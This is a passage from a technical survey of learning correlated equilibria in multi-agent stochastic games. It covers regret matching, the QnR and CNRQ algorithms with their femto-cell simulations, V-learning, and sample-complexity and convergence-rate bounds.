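Kash, Sullins and Hofmann (2020), in *Combining No-regret and Q-learning*, tested one such approach on the keep-or-send game. They placed a no-regret learner in each state, meaning a rule whose average loss from not having played the best fixed action tends to zero, and used the Q-values as its rewards. With all six rules they tried, the average Q-values approached the equilibrium table, but with four of them player 1's average probability of sending settled on a value other than 2/3. Those four cases illustrate the 2005 theorem, because the correct Q-values did not lead to the equilibrium policy.

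The other two rules reached 2/3, and both their current and average policies settled. One was a new variant of regret matching, which favours actions in proportion to how much the player regrets not having played them. The other was optimistic multiplicative weights, which gives extra weight to the latest rewards. Both keep a running record of past rewards or regrets, so their policies depend on more than the current Q-values. Kash and colleagues had no proof that these rules work in stochastic games, and each of their learners could see the other's current policy. The optimistic rule's policy settled only when the rule counted the latest reward three or more times, although counting it twice is enough for convergence in some simpler games.

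Another solution is to use a different kind of equilibrium. Zhang and Mazumdar (2025), in *Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics*, assumed that players dislike uncertainty about the opponent and don't respond perfectly to payoffs. Each trait adds a penalty to the player's objective. If the penalties are strong enough, every two-player stage game has exactly one equilibrium, and a small change in the payoffs moves it only slightly. The jump at d = 0 disappears, and the update is a contraction if the discount factor is small enough.

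If the players have m₁ and m₂ actions, the discount factor must be below α/(α + 2L(√m₁ + √m₂)), where α measures how strongly the penalties pin down the equilibrium and L measures how sharply the uncertainty penalty can change. With two actions each and α equal to L, the limit is about 0.15, far below the discount factor of 3/4 in the keep-or-send game. Even below this limit, the players reach an equilibrium of the modified objectives, so one of them might still gain by deviating in the original game.

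### How often it happens

To find out how common such failures are outside hand-built games, Zinkevich and colleagues ran value iteration on randomly generated games. Rewards were whole numbers from 0 to 99, each joint action led to one randomly chosen state, and the discount factor was 0.75. They ran 1,000 rounds per game and counted the values as converged if the last two rounds differed by at most 0.0001. They counted a cycle if the values repeated to the same accuracy with a period of up to 100 rounds.

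The first batch consisted of turn-taking games with 2 to 5 states and 2 to 10 actions for the chooser, with 1,000 games for each of the 36 combinations. Value iteration converged to a stationary policy in most of them. Among the games where it didn't, 48% had no deterministic stationary equilibrium, and such games made up as much as 5% of the total. The remaining failures had one that value iteration did not find. If cycles of length 100 or less count as convergence, value iteration converged in 99.99% of the games.

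In the second batch, both players chose simultaneously in every state, and the experimenters generated 100 games per setting. They compared eight methods: friend, foe, utilitarian Nash, and CE with the utilitarian, egalitarian, republican and two dictatorial rules, one favouring each player. The methods converged to a stationary equilibrium less often as the number of states grew, because a cycle in any subset of the states prevents it. In 26% of the games with 10 states and 3 actions per player, none of the eight methods reached a stationary equilibrium. Utilitarian CE converged to a cyclic equilibrium about 99% of the time.

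The 26% is how often these methods failed, since every game has a stationary equilibrium. It comes from 100 games, so the true rate for this kind of game could plausibly be anywhere from about 18% to 35%. The high success rate for cycles may also depend on the discount factor. At 0.75, rewards more than a few steps away hardly matter, which tends to keep cycles short. At discount factors close to 1, the quitting game has a cycle far longer than the cut-off of 100.

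Random games have no structure, so games that people design may behave differently, and some of these do produce cycles. Besides the cycle in grid game 1, Greenwald and colleagues reported cycles in a model of online sellers who use programs to set prices. They left open whether value iteration always ends in a cycle in general-sum games, and whether every turn-taking game has a deterministic cyclic equilibrium.

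## Replacing the equilibrium solver with no-regret learning, up to 2014

CE-Q solves a linear program at every step and needs every player's Q-table to set it up. Players of a repeated game can reach correlated equilibrium without solving a linear program or knowing each other's Q-tables. Each player tracks the reward it would have received by acting differently and adjusts its play accordingly. Two algorithms, QnR and CNRQ, replace CE-Q's solver with a rule of this kind.

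### Regret matching

The rule comes from Hart and Mas-Colell, in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* (2000), who called it regret matching. The same players play one matrix game over and over. After t rounds, player i looks back at all the rounds in which it played action j and works out how much more it would have earned with action k, had the others done the same as before:

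D(j, k) = (1/t) Σ [uᵢ(k, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(j, a₋ᵢ)], summed over the rounds in which i played j,

where uᵢ is the player's payoff and a₋ᵢ the others' actions in that round. The regret R(j, k) is D(j, k) if that number is positive, and 0 otherwise. A player with m actions has m(m − 1) such numbers, which form its regret matrix.

If the player's last action was j, then in the next round it switches to each other action k with probability R(j, k)/μ, and otherwise repeats j. The constant μ has to be large enough that the player always has some chance of repeating j. Any number above m − 1 times the largest payoff difference between two of the player's actions is large enough.

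The player needs to know its own payoffs and see what the others do. It doesn't need to know their payoffs, so the rule is uncoupled, and it doesn't predict their next moves. Hart and Mas-Colell proved that if every player follows the rule, the frequencies of the joint actions converge with probability 1 to the set of correlated equilibria.

### Four rounds of Chicken

In Chicken, a driver who replaces L (leave) by S (stay on course) gains 1 if the other driver leaves and loses 2 if the other stays. Replacing S by L gains 2 if the other stays and loses 1 if the other leaves. The largest difference is 2, so μ = 3 is large enough. Suppose the drivers begin with a crash, and chance then produces this sequence:

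| Round | Joint action | Player 1's D for its last action | Chance that player 1 switches | Player 2's D for its last action | Chance that player 2 switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S, S | 2 | 2/3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| 2 | L, L | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| 3 | S, L | (2 − 1)/3 = 1/3 | 1/9 | (1 − 2)/3 = −1/3 | 0 |
| 4 | S, L | (2 − 1 − 1)/4 = 0 | 0 | (1 − 2 − 2)/4 = −3/4 | 0 |

After the crash, each driver wishes it had left, and both leave in round 2. Each then mildly regrets not staying on course, because the other left. In round 3 player 1 acts on that regret and stays, while player 2 leaves again. From round 4 on, neither driver regrets its last action, so they repeat (S, L) forever, with player 1 getting 7 and player 2 getting 2 each round.

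Player 1 still has a regret of 1/4 from round 2, when it left but should have stayed. This regret shrinks as 1/t and has no effect, because player 1 never plays L again. After 100 rounds, (S, L) makes up 98% of play, and the frequencies are approaching the deterministic equilibrium that favours player 1.

Player 2 was just as likely to switch in round 3. If only player 2 had switched, the drivers could have settled on (L, S) in the same way.

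### Why the frequencies approach the equilibrium set

Let z be the frequencies of the joint actions so far. Player 1's average gain from replacing L by S is z(LL) − 2z(LS), since it would gain 1 in every LL round and lose 2 in every LS round. This is at most zero exactly when 2z(LS) ≥ z(LL), which is the first rationality constraint of Chicken. The same equivalence holds for every player and every pair of actions in any game, so the frequencies form a CE exactly when no player has any regret. If the largest regret is ε, a player who receives recommendations drawn from the frequencies can gain at most ε on average by replacing one action with another.

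It remains to show that regrets vanish. Hart and Mas-Colell did this first for a close relative of their rule, in which the player ignores its last action. It draws its next action from a balanced distribution p, meaning one under which the flow into each action equals the flow out of it. With two actions, the condition is

p(L) R(L, S) = p(S) R(S, L).

Suppose the other driver's next action makes S better than L by some amount d, which may be negative. The player's accumulated regret about L then changes by p(L)d on average, and its accumulated regret about S by −p(S)d. Weight these changes by the current regrets and add them:

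R(L, S) p(L) d − R(S, L) p(S) d = 0.

So if the regrets are the coordinates of a point, the expected step is at right angles to the line from the origin to that point, and the squared distance from the origin grows by at most a constant c per round, on average. After t rounds the accumulated regret is at most about √(ct), and the regret per round is at most about √(c/t), which tends to zero. The argument holds whatever the other players do, as long as they can't see the draw in advance.

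Regret matching only approximates this. One round barely changes an average over many, so a player's switching probabilities stay nearly constant over a block of rounds, and its actions within the block roughly follow the balanced distribution. The proof relies on players having some chance of repeating an action. Without that chance, two players of Battle of the Sexes who start mismatched would stay mismatched forever, as they do when each plays a best response to the other's last action. With μ = 3, each player switches with probability 1/3 after (A, B), so with probability 4/9 exactly one of them switches and they match.

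Regret matching, the simpler rule, drives regrets to zero if all the players use it, but opponents who know that a player is using it can keep that player's regrets positive. The balanced version drives a player's regrets to zero whatever the opponents do, but it requires solving a small system of equations every round.

The result is a correlated equilibrium even though each player randomises on its own. The players' draws are independent given the history, but they all see the same history, so their probabilities move together without a referee. Suppose that the history leads both players of Battle of the Sexes to choose A in odd rounds and B in even ones. Nothing is random in any round, but over time (A, A) and (B, B) each occur half the time, which independent draws from two fixed strategies could never produce.

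### Weaker regrets, and players who see less

A player can keep a shorter record of one number for each action k, which is how much more it would have earned by playing k in every round so far. James Hannan showed in 1957 that a player can drive all these regrets to zero whatever the others do. If every player does so, the frequencies approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria, because the regret for an action is what the player would have gained by committing to it in advance.

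The two kinds of regret differ when rock-paper-scissors players always tie and use the three actions equally often. This joint play is a CCE but not a CE, because the players' coarse regrets are zero but each has a regret of 1/3 per round for not having played paper whenever it played rock. Minimizing coarse regret is enough to learn optimal strategies in two-player zero-sum games, according to the slides of Greenwald's 2005 talk.

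Hart and Mas-Colell also described a version for a player who doesn't know the game and can't see the others' actions. Such a player can't calculate what k would have earned in place of j, so it estimates this from the rounds in which it played k. It weights each of those rounds by the probability it gave to j in that round divided by the probability it gave to k. If it was three times as likely to play L as S, a round of S counts three times in the estimate of what S would have earned in place of L.

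When regret shrinks at a rate of order 1/√t, reducing it from 0.1 to 0.01 takes a hundred times as many rounds. No rule can do better against an opponent who plays at random, since chance alone causes errors of that size. But players who all use suitable rules can do better against one another. *Õ(T⁻¹) Convergence to (Coarse) Correlated Equilibria in Full-Information General-Sum Markov Games* (Mao, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) reports that later uncoupled rules reach a rate of about 1/t in repeated matrix games.

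### QnR: a virtual game between two moves

Regret matching works on a game with fixed payoffs. In a stochastic game, the stage-game payoffs are Q-values, which change as the players learn. In *Correlated and No-Regret Learning in Markov Games*, Greenwald, Hall and Gondek proposed algorithms that combine no-regret rules with Q-learning to learn equilibria and Q-values at the same time. The best-known of them, QnR, has two loops, which Hakami and Dehghan describe as follows.

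1. The agents act in state s. Each sees the joint action, its own reward and the next state s′.
2. Each agent values s′ by the frequencies of joint play there: Vᵢ(s′) = Σ π(a) Qᵢ(s′, a), where π(a) is the frequency of a.
3. Each agent updates its own Q-table with that value, as in CE-Q.
4. The inner loop starts. The agents play a virtual game for many rounds, with their current Q-values as payoffs, and each follows a no-regret rule. No time passes in the real environment.
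5. When the regrets have vanished, each agent uses its average behaviour in the virtual game, with a little exploration, to choose its next real action.

An inner loop of no-regret learning replaces the equilibrium solver. An agent doesn't need the other agents' rewards or Q-tables, so it keeps one table instead of the n that CE-Q requires, although that table still covers all joint actions.

In practice, the virtual game requires the agents to show one another thousands of pretend moves between two real ones, and to agree on when each round takes place. The inner loop also starts afresh every time. If the next state is Chicken, the virtual drivers may settle on (S, L) at one visit and on (L, S) at the next, even though the Q-values are the same. Player 1's value for the state would then jump from 7 to 2 by chance. A linear-programming solver avoids this because it returns the same equilibrium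 whenever the Q-values are the same.

Another difficulty is that each agent in step 5 draws its real action from its own average, independently of the others. The virtual game may have reached a CE that relies on correlation, but these draws don't reproduce it. Hakami and Dehghan note that nobody had analysed whether QnR converges.

### CNRQ: one loop at three speeds

Hakami and Dehghan's own algorithm, constrained no-regret Q-learning (CNRQ), removes the virtual game. The agents update both regrets and Q-values after every real move, but the regrets change faster. The Q-values hardly change while the regrets adapt, so the agents are in effect playing a fixed matrix game. By the time the Q-values change noticeably, the regrets have nearly always finished adapting.

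CNRQ also handles limits on costs. Each agent k has a cost cₖ at every step, such as the power it uses, and must keep its discounted average below a limit Dₖ. The agent puts a price λₖ on its cost, known as a Lagrange multiplier, and replaces its reward uₖ by

ℓₖ = uₖ − λₖ(cₖ − Dₖ).

With a price of 2, a cost of 1 and a limit of 0.75, the agent subtracts 0.5 from its reward. The price rises when the agent overspends and falls when it underspends.

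After each joint action a in state s, every agent does the following.

1. It moves its record of the joint frequencies in s a small step towards a, at the fast rate.
2. It computes ℓₖ and observes the next state s′.
3. It values s′ by the recorded frequencies and its own Q-table: Vₖ(s′) = Σ π(a′) Qₖ(s′, a′).
4. It moves Qₖ(s, a) towards (1 − γ)ℓₖ + γVₖ(s′), at the middle rate.
5. It changes its price by cₖ − Dₖ times the slow rate, and keeps it between zero and a fixed maximum.
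6. It updates its regrets in s at the fast rate. The gain from having played j instead of i is Qₖ(s, j, a₋ₖ) − Qₖ(s, i, a₋ₖ), with the others' actions as they were.
7. It turns its regrets in s into switching probabilities, as in regret matching.
8. It draws its next action from the balanced distribution for s′, except that with a small probability it picks an action at random.

Each of the three rates must meet the usual conditions for Q-learning. The ratio of the middle rate to the fast one must tend to zero, and so must the ratio of the slow rate to the middle one. Rates of n^−0.6, n^−0.8 and 1/n qualify, where n is the number of updates, but they separate slowly. The fast rate is only about 6 times the middle one after 10,000 updates and about 40 times after 100 million.

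CNRQ also fixes one of the failures of separate CE-Q learners, which value a state by an equilibrium that nobody plays there. CNRQ agents value it by the recorded frequencies of their own play. If they keep choosing (A, B) in Battle of the Sexes, the value of the state falls towards 0, and they learn to take a certain payoff of 1 instead.

### Four femto-cells and a macro-cell

Hakami and Dehghan tested CNRQ in simulations of a mobile phone network with one macro-cell, a large base station that covers the whole area, and four femto-cells, small base stations in homes or offices. The cells share a radio band and interfere with one another, so more power gives a user a faster connection but slows everyone else's.

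In the first scenario, one phone in each femto-cell chooses at every step between sending at 1 milliwatt and not sending. Its reward is its data rate. The state records whether a macro-cell user is transmitting, which it does at 5 milliwatts. Each phone's average power must stay below 0.75 milliwatts, so it can send at most three quarters of the time.

In the second scenario, the femto-cell stations transmit to the phones, each at 0, 10 or 100 milliwatts, while the macro-cell transmits at 500. The state is the number of packets waiting at the macro-cell, where an average of 5.5 new ones arrive per millisecond. The femto-cells must keep the average queue at or below 10 packets. Too much interference makes the queue grow, but the femto-cells don't benefit from keeping it short.

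The comparison was with the centralised and semi-distributed versions of utilitarian CE-Q, to which Hakami and Dehghan added the same kind of price.

| | First scenario: total data rate | First scenario: power limit | Second scenario: total data rate | Second scenario: queue limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised CE-Q | Highest | Met | Below semi-distributed CE-Q | Met |
| CNRQ | Second | Met | Below semi-distributed CE-Q | Met |
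| Semi-distributed CE-Q | Lowest | Met | Highest, by a little | Broken by a wide margin |

The last row shows the effect of mis-coordination. The semi-distributed agents computed the right kind of equilibrium but failed to play it, so the macro-cell's queue grew far beyond its limit. This happened at every arrival rate from 4.5 to 8.5 packets per millisecond, while CNRQ and centralised CE-Q kept the queue within its limit. CNRQ also needed less computation per step than semi-distributed CE-Q. With three power levels and four agents, the linear program has 81 variables and 24 rationality constraints, whereas a CNRQ agent updates its joint frequencies and at most six regrets.

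The first scenario is an easy test, though. The phones' choices don't affect when the macro-cell user transmits, so every joint action in a state leads to the same future. Future rewards then add the same amount to every entry of the stage game, so its equilibria stay the same when the values change. Only the second scenario has the feedback between actions, states and values that makes stochastic games difficult.

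Hakami and Dehghan also say that the phones need only their own data rate and power use as feedback, but in step 1 each agent has to see every other agent's action. In a real network, somebody would have to broadcast the power levels.

### What the proof covers

The paper includes a convergence proof for CNRQ. According to its abstract, CNRQ converges to the set of stationary correlated equilibria. The proof treats the three speeds one at a time.

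At the fast speed the Q-values can be treated as constant, so each state is a fixed matrix game and Hart and Mas-Colell's argument applies. However, the agents don't visit all states equally often, and the CE of a stage game is usually not unique. *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation with Differential Inclusions* (Perkins and Leslie, 2011) handles both complications. Its theory needs only that every entry gets some minimum share of the updates, which exploration provides as long as the agents keep returning to every state. It also allows the direction of an update to be any member of a set rather than a single vector, so multiple equilibria are not an obstacle. Because the agents never stop exploring, the frequencies approach a small neighbourhood of the set of CEs rather than the set itself. The proof doesn't establish which part of the set they approach.

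The argument falls short at the middle speed. Hakami and Dehghan show that for any *fixed* policy the Q-update is a contraction, so the Q-values converge to the values of that policy. They conclude that one Q-table attracts the process from every starting point. But the policy is some CE of the stage games that the current Q-values define, and it can change whenever they do.

Battle of the Sexes, repeated forever as a game with a single state, shows that not every run of learning can converge to the same Q-table. Take γ = 0.9 and rewards scaled by 0.1. If the players always choose (A, A), player 1's Q-value for (A, A) is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 2 = 2. If they always choose (B, B), that Q-value is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.1. Both policies are stationary CEs, so there are at least two Q-tables at which learning can settle.

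The same step doesn't rule out cycles, as the proof would need it to. In the keep-or-send game, too, the Q-values converge for any fixed policy, and their errors shrink by a factor of 3/4 per round, but value iteration still cycles because each change in the values changes the policy. CNRQ may still converge in that game, since its small steps average over many changes of policy, but the proof gives no reason to think so, and Hakami and Dehghan didn't test a game of this type. Most of the no-regret rules that Kash and colleagues later tried on the keep-or-send game missed the equilibrium policy.

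The argument does hold where all CEs of a stage game give the players the same values, as in two-player zero-sum games without cost limits. The Q-update is then a contraction even though the policy changes. In other games, the argument for the slow speed has the same weakness as the argument for the middle one. The proof treats the best achievable value as a function of the price alone, but in a game with several equilibria an agent's value also depends on which equilibrium the agents have reached.

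### Nobody chooses the equilibrium

Regret matching converges to the set of CEs, but the frequencies of joint actions need not converge to any point in it. For example, the CE of Chicken with p(LL) = 0.4, p(LS) = p(SL) = 0.28 and p(SS) = 0.04 satisfies all four rationality constraints strictly. If the frequencies came close to it and stayed there, neither driver would have any regret, so they would repeat one joint action forever and the frequencies would move away. Hart and Mas-Colell concluded that the frequencies either converge to a deterministic Nash equilibrium or leave the set of CEs infinitely often, by ever smaller amounts.

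So a designer can't choose the utilitarian or the egalitarian equilibrium, as CE-Q allows. The history of play determines which equilibrium the players reach, and it may be a bad one. Greenwald's 2005 slides list this as an open problem for no-regret learners, using a coordination game in which each player gets 5 if both play D, 4 if both play Q, and 0 otherwise. If the players start at (Q, Q), switching alone would have lowered either player's payoff from 4 to 0, so neither has any regret and they stay there permanently, although both would prefer (D, D).

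In a stochastic game, which correlated equilibrium the learners happen to reach at one state also affects the values of earlier states. If the empirical frequencies of play keep moving within the set of correlated equilibria, the update targets for the Q-values at those earlier states keep changing.

### Correlation that exists only in the history

The players' actions are correlated through a history that they all observe while they learn. If they stop learning and each keeps only its own average behaviour as its final policy, they draw their actions independently and the correlation is lost.

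Greenwald's slides show the loss in a game named after Shapley, where each player has three actions. Both get 0 if their actions match, and otherwise one gets 1 and the other 0, depending on the pair. One CE puts probability 1/6 on each of the six pairs that don't match, so each player gets 1/2 on average and uses its three actions equally often. If the players later draw their actions independently, each with probability 1/3, they match a third of the time and each gets only 1/3 on average.

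CNRQ agents can avoid this because each stores the frequencies of joint actions, not just of its own actions. They have all seen the same joint actions, so their records are identical if they use the same starting values and the same fast rate. With a common random seed, they could draw joint actions from these records and stay correlated after learning ends. Without a common seed or another shared signal, they have to keep learning to stay correlated.

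## V-learning and decentralised guarantees, from 2021

CE-Q, QnR and CNRQ all store a value for every joint action, and the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of players. Ten players with five actions each have 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 joint actions, so each player needs that many Q-values per state, which take up 78 megabytes at eight bytes each. Players learn about an entry only by playing that joint action, so the experience they need grows with the table. If each player tracked only its own actions, the ten together would need 50 numbers per state.

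Three papers showed at about the same time that such small tables are enough to learn correlated equilibria: *V-Learning* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2021), *When Can We Learn General-Sum Markov Games* (Song, Mei and Bai, 2022) and *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Decentralized General-Sum Markov Games* (Mao and Başar, 2021). All three used versions of V-learning, which Yu Bai, Chi Jin and Tiancheng Yu had introduced in 2020 for two-player zero-sum games.

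### One step of V-learning

The guarantees apply to games played in episodes that all start in the same state and last H steps. At each step, each player receives a reward between 0 and 1, without discounting. Values and policies may depend on the step as well as the state, so a player's value for state s at step h is V_h(s), which is at most H + 1 − h. Because the episode ends, V_h(s) never depends on itself, so the loop that made values cycle in the keep-or-send game cannot arise.

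During learning, a player observes the state, its own action and its own reward. It doesn't need to know how many other players there are. For every state and step, it stores a count of visits, a probability for each of its actions, and a value estimate that starts at the maximum. At step h in state s, it does the following.

1. It draws an action from its current policy for s and h.
2. It receives a reward r and sees the next state s′.
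3. It adds one to its count of visits to s at step h. Call the new count t.
4. It updates V_h(s) ← (1 − αₜ) V_h(s) + αₜ (r + V_{h+1}(s′) + βₜ), with αₜ = (H + 1)/(H + t), and caps the value it uses elsewhere at H + 1 − h.
5. It reports the loss (H − r − V_{h+1}(s′))/H for the action it took to a bandit algorithm, which returns a new policy for s and h.

For example, suppose a player in a two-step game visits a state for the third time at step 1, with an old estimate of 1.4. The player earns 0.5 and moves to a state that it values at 0.8. The learning rate is 3/5, so the new estimate, leaving out βₜ, is 0.4 × 1.4 + 0.6 × 1.3 = 1.34. The bandit algorithm receives a loss of (2 − 1.3)/2 = 0.35.

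The bonus βₜ shrinks like 1/√t. Together with the high starting values, it makes rarely visited states look attractive, so the players explore them.

No player solves a stage game in these five steps. The estimate is based on rewards from the actions the players actually take, so unlike CE-Q's estimates, it cannot depend on an equilibrium that nobody plays.

### Which bandit algorithm leads to which equilibrium

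A bandit algorithm repeatedly chooses among several actions and learns only the payoff of the action it chose. V-learning needs an adversarial bandit algorithm, which has low regret however the payoffs change, because the payoff of a player's action changes whenever the other players change their policies.

Mao and Başar's version makes up for the missing payoffs by dividing each observed loss by the probability of the action. If the player in the example chose its action with probability 0.25, it estimates that action's loss as 0.35/0.25 = 1.4 and the losses of its other actions as 0. Averaged over the random draw, the first estimate is 0.25 × 1.4 = 0.35, which is the true loss, and the estimates for the other actions are also correct on average. Adding a small constant to the probability keeps the estimates from becoming extremely large when an action is very unlikely. The player then shifts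 probability away from actions with high estimated losses.

As in a repeated matrix game, players reach a CCE if they have low regret against the best single action (external regret), and a CE if they have low regret against the best rule for replacing each action with another (swap regret).

Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour showed in 2007 how to obtain low swap regret from ordinary algorithms. The player runs one copy of the algorithm for each of its actions, and copy j proposes a distribution to use whenever the player would have played j. The player then finds a distribution p such that drawing j from p, and then an action from copy j's proposal, produces actions with the same distribution p. This is much like the balanced distribution in regret matching. The player gives each copy j a share p(j) of the loss.

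### The output policy

The players' final policies need not form an equilibrium. The guarantee covers an output policy, which the players assemble from the policies they used in all K episodes of learning. Jin and colleagues define it by how the players carry it out:

1. Before a new episode, the players draw a common number k, with all values from 1 to K equally likely.
2. At step h in state s, they look up the visits to s at step h that took place before episode k.
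3. They draw one of these visits with a common random number, and k becomes the number of the episode in which it took place. A visit's probability is the weight it has in the value estimate.
4. Each player draws its own action from the policy it had for s and h in episode k.
5. At the next step they return to point 2 with the new k.

Suppose K is 1,000 and the first draw gives episode 900. The players were in the starting state in all 899 earlier episodes. The second draw picks one of these, say episode 850, and each player uses its step-1 policy from that episode. The game then moves to state x. If the players had been in x at step 2 in 300 episodes before episode 850, the next draw picks one of those, perhaps episode 790.

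The draws must follow one another like this because of how V-learning computes its values. In episode 850, the players updated their step-1 values using their estimate of x at the time, which was based on their earlier visits to x. To earn the estimated value, a policy must therefore continue in x as the players had learned to play there by episode 850. Jin and colleagues note that, apart from the bonus, the estimate for the starting state is then a noisy estimate of what the output policy earns.

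The output policy therefore depends on the history of the new episode. Players who reach state x at a given step may act differently after replaying episode 850 than after replaying episode 200.

### Why the draw must be common

The correlation between the players comes from the shared draw. Suppose that in a one-step Battle of the Sexes, the players settled on (A, A) in one long phase of learning and on (B, B) in another, and that a randomly drawn episode is equally likely to come from either phase. The players always match if they share a draw, but only half the time if each draws its own episode, as they did with separate coins.

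Jin and colleagues give all players the same random seed before they play, and the players need no further communication. They have all seen the same states, so their visit counts agree and, using the seed, they all select the same episode. Mao and Başar describe the seed as replacing the trusted coordinator, or referee.

In Chicken, a shared seed meant the referee's advice was no longer private, because each driver could work out the joint action. V-learning players know which episode they are replaying, but each stores only its own policies. The guarantee depends on players not having each other's policies, because its definitions let a deviating player use the history of the current episode and, for a CE, its own recommended action, but not the common draw of which episode to replay. For example, if the stored policies in rock-paper-scissors produced only ties, a player who knew the replayed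 episode and the opponent's policy in it could win every time.

The players' tables are small, but they must also keep a long record of their past policies. Jin and colleagues give the total storage as HSK times the sum of the players' action counts, where S is the number of states. For ten players with five actions each, that is 50 numbers per episode for each state and step. After about 195,000 episodes, the full record is larger than one joint distribution over the 9,765,625 joint actions. A player can save space by storing a policy only when it changes, which happens at only one state per step. The record grows in proportion to the number of players, while the joint distribution grows exponentially, so the record compares much better with twenty players than with ten.

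### Why recent visits weigh more

The learning rate αₜ = (H + 1)/(H + t) falls more slowly than 1/t, the rate that weights all visits equally, so recent visits have more weight. In a five-step game, after many visits to a state, the older half of those visits has only about 1.6% of the weight. This helps because the early visits relied on poor estimates of the next state's value.

The rate also limits how far errors build up. Each update at step h reuses old estimates from step h + 1, so an error in one estimate can enter many updates. With this rate, the weights that one visit receives in all later updates add up to 1 + 1/H. The total error therefore grows by at most that factor from one step to the step before it, and by a factor of less than e ≈ 2.72 over the whole episode. With a plain average, the sum of these weights would keep growing as learning went on. Mao and Başar's proof uses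 this argument, and the rate comes from a 2018 analysis of single-agent Q-learning.

### How many episodes the players need

The table lists how many episodes are enough to learn an ε-approximate equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than ε per episode by deviating. A is the largest number of actions any player has, and the bounds leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Method | CCE | CE |
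|---|---|---|
| Mao and Başar | H⁶SA/ε² | – |
| Song and colleagues | H⁵SA/ε² | H⁶SA²/ε² |
| Jin and colleagues | H⁵SA/ε² | H⁵SA²/ε² |

The best earlier result, by Qinghua Liu and colleagues in 2021, used a central learner and needed H⁴S²/ε² episodes times the number of joint actions. With ten states, five steps, ten players with five actions each, and ε = 0.1 (2% of the highest possible total reward), the formula for V-learning gives about 16 million episodes and the one for the central learner gives about 61 trillion.

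The V-learning bounds depend only logarithmically on the number of players, because a bandit algorithm's regret bound holds whatever the other players do, however many there are. In Jin and colleagues' bounds, learning a CE takes A times as many episodes as learning a CCE, because the bound on swap regret is larger by a factor of √A and the number of episodes grows with the square of the regret.

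Any method that succeeds in every game needs at least about H³SA/ε² episodes. Mao and Başar derive this bound by giving every player but one a single action, which turns the game into an ordinary single-agent problem. V-learning is therefore within a factor of H² of the best possible result for CCE. By contrast, Song and colleagues point out that the number of samples needed to find an approximate Nash equilibrium must grow exponentially with the number of players, even in one-step games with two actions per player.

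In two-player zero-sum games, V-learning finds a Nash equilibrium in H⁵SA/ε² episodes, and the players don't need a common seed. Jin and colleagues also give a variant in which the value estimates can only fall. Its policies depend only on the state and the step, so the players don't have to keep the whole history.

### Some equilibrium, but which one?

In a general-sum game, the theorems guarantee that no player can gain much by leaving the output policy, but they don't establish how good that policy is. Mao and Başar explain that measuring regret requires an equilibrium to compare with, and a general-sum game can have several with different values. They use the values of the output policy as the standard. The equilibrium the learners reach depends on their own history, and the theorem would hold equally well for any other.

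Mao and Başar's example game, Hawk-Dove, is a version of Chicken that shows how much the theorem leaves open. Each player gets 4 if both yield and 0 if neither does. If only one yields, that player gets 1 and the other gets 5. A referee who randomizes equally among the three outcomes in which at least one player yields gives each player 10/3 on average, and this is a CCE. Replacing the outcome in which both yield with the one in which neither does gives a CE worth only 2 to each player. A V-learning run that ended at either equilibrium would satisfy the theorem.

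Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (2026) note in *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* that V-learning also gives no regret guarantee for the policies players use while learning. They study learners without shared randomness, for whom the limits on efficient learning are much stricter.

### Updating values in blocks

In V-learning, the value estimates change at every visit, so each bandit algorithm's learning target keeps changing, and the algorithm must have low regret under the unusual weights described above. Mao, Yang and colleagues simplified this in *On Improving Model-Free Algorithms for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) by dividing the visits to each state and step into blocks called stages.

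The first block has H visits, and each later block is about 1 + 1/H times as long as the one before. In a five-step game, the lengths are 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 12 and so on. The policy changes at every visit, but the value estimate changes only at the end of a block, when the player replaces it with the block's average result plus a bonus. The bandit algorithm then restarts from equal probabilities. Within a block, the estimates a player uses for a state hardly change, so a standard bandit algorithm with unweighted regret is enough. The method finds a CE in H⁵SA²/ε² episodes, which matches Jin and colleagues' bound.

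### Faster convergence with full information

A bound proportional to 1/ε² means that the gap, the most any player can gain by deviating, shrinks like 1/√K over K episodes. Cai, Luo and colleagues (*Near-Optimal Policy Optimization for Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games*, 2024) point out that no method can improve on this rate if the players must learn the game by playing it.

Players can do better with full information, where an oracle gives each player the expected payoff of each of its actions in every state, given the others' current policies. There is no sampling noise, and T is the number of rounds of updates to all states, not the number of episodes played.

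| Method | CCE | CE |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier rates | T^(−3/4) | T^(−1/2) |
| Cai and colleagues, 2024 | (log T)²/T | (log T)²/T |
| Mao and colleagues, 2024 | (log T)⁵/T | (log T)/T |
| Yorulmaz and Basar, 2025 | (log T)/T | – |

The third row is from Mao and colleagues, whose 2024 paper on full-information games answered a question other researchers had left open. The last row is from Yorulmaz and Basar's *Near Optimal Convergence to Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games* (2025). These methods need only a little more than ten times as many rounds to reduce the gap from 0.1 to 0.01, rather than a hundred times as many.

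In these optimistic methods, each player counts the latest payoffs twice, with the second count serving as a forecast of the next payoffs. The forecast is good if the other players change their policies slowly. A player's regret is at most a small term, plus a term for how much the others' policies moved, minus a term for how much its own policy moved. When the learning rate is small enough, the movement terms cancel in the sum over all players, and total regret grows only like log T.

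But a small total does not mean every player's regret is small, because one player's negative regret can offset another's positive regret. Swap regret is never negative, since replacing every action with itself changes nothing, so the argument works directly for CE. External regret can be negative, which explains why the faster rate was proved first for CE, the stronger equilibrium notion. Yorulmaz and Basar solved the problem with an algorithm that lowers a player's learning rate when all of that player's regrets are strongly negative. They proved that the relevant regret cannot be negative in an equivalent form of the algorithm.

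Their bound also grows much more slowly with the number of actions. For 100 actions, the factor (log A)² is about 21, while A^(5/2) in Mao and colleagues' bound for CE is 100,000.

The constants in these bounds are large. For two players with two actions each and two steps, Mao and colleagues' theorem guarantees a gap below 0.1 only after about 150 million rounds, although they did not try to reduce the constants. In their simulation of a game with two players, two states and two actions per player, the gap multiplied by T soon levelled off, as a 1/T rate predicts. Yorulmaz and Basar found the predicted rate in nine random games of the same size. Nobody has tested whether this rate holds in large games at practical numbers of rounds.

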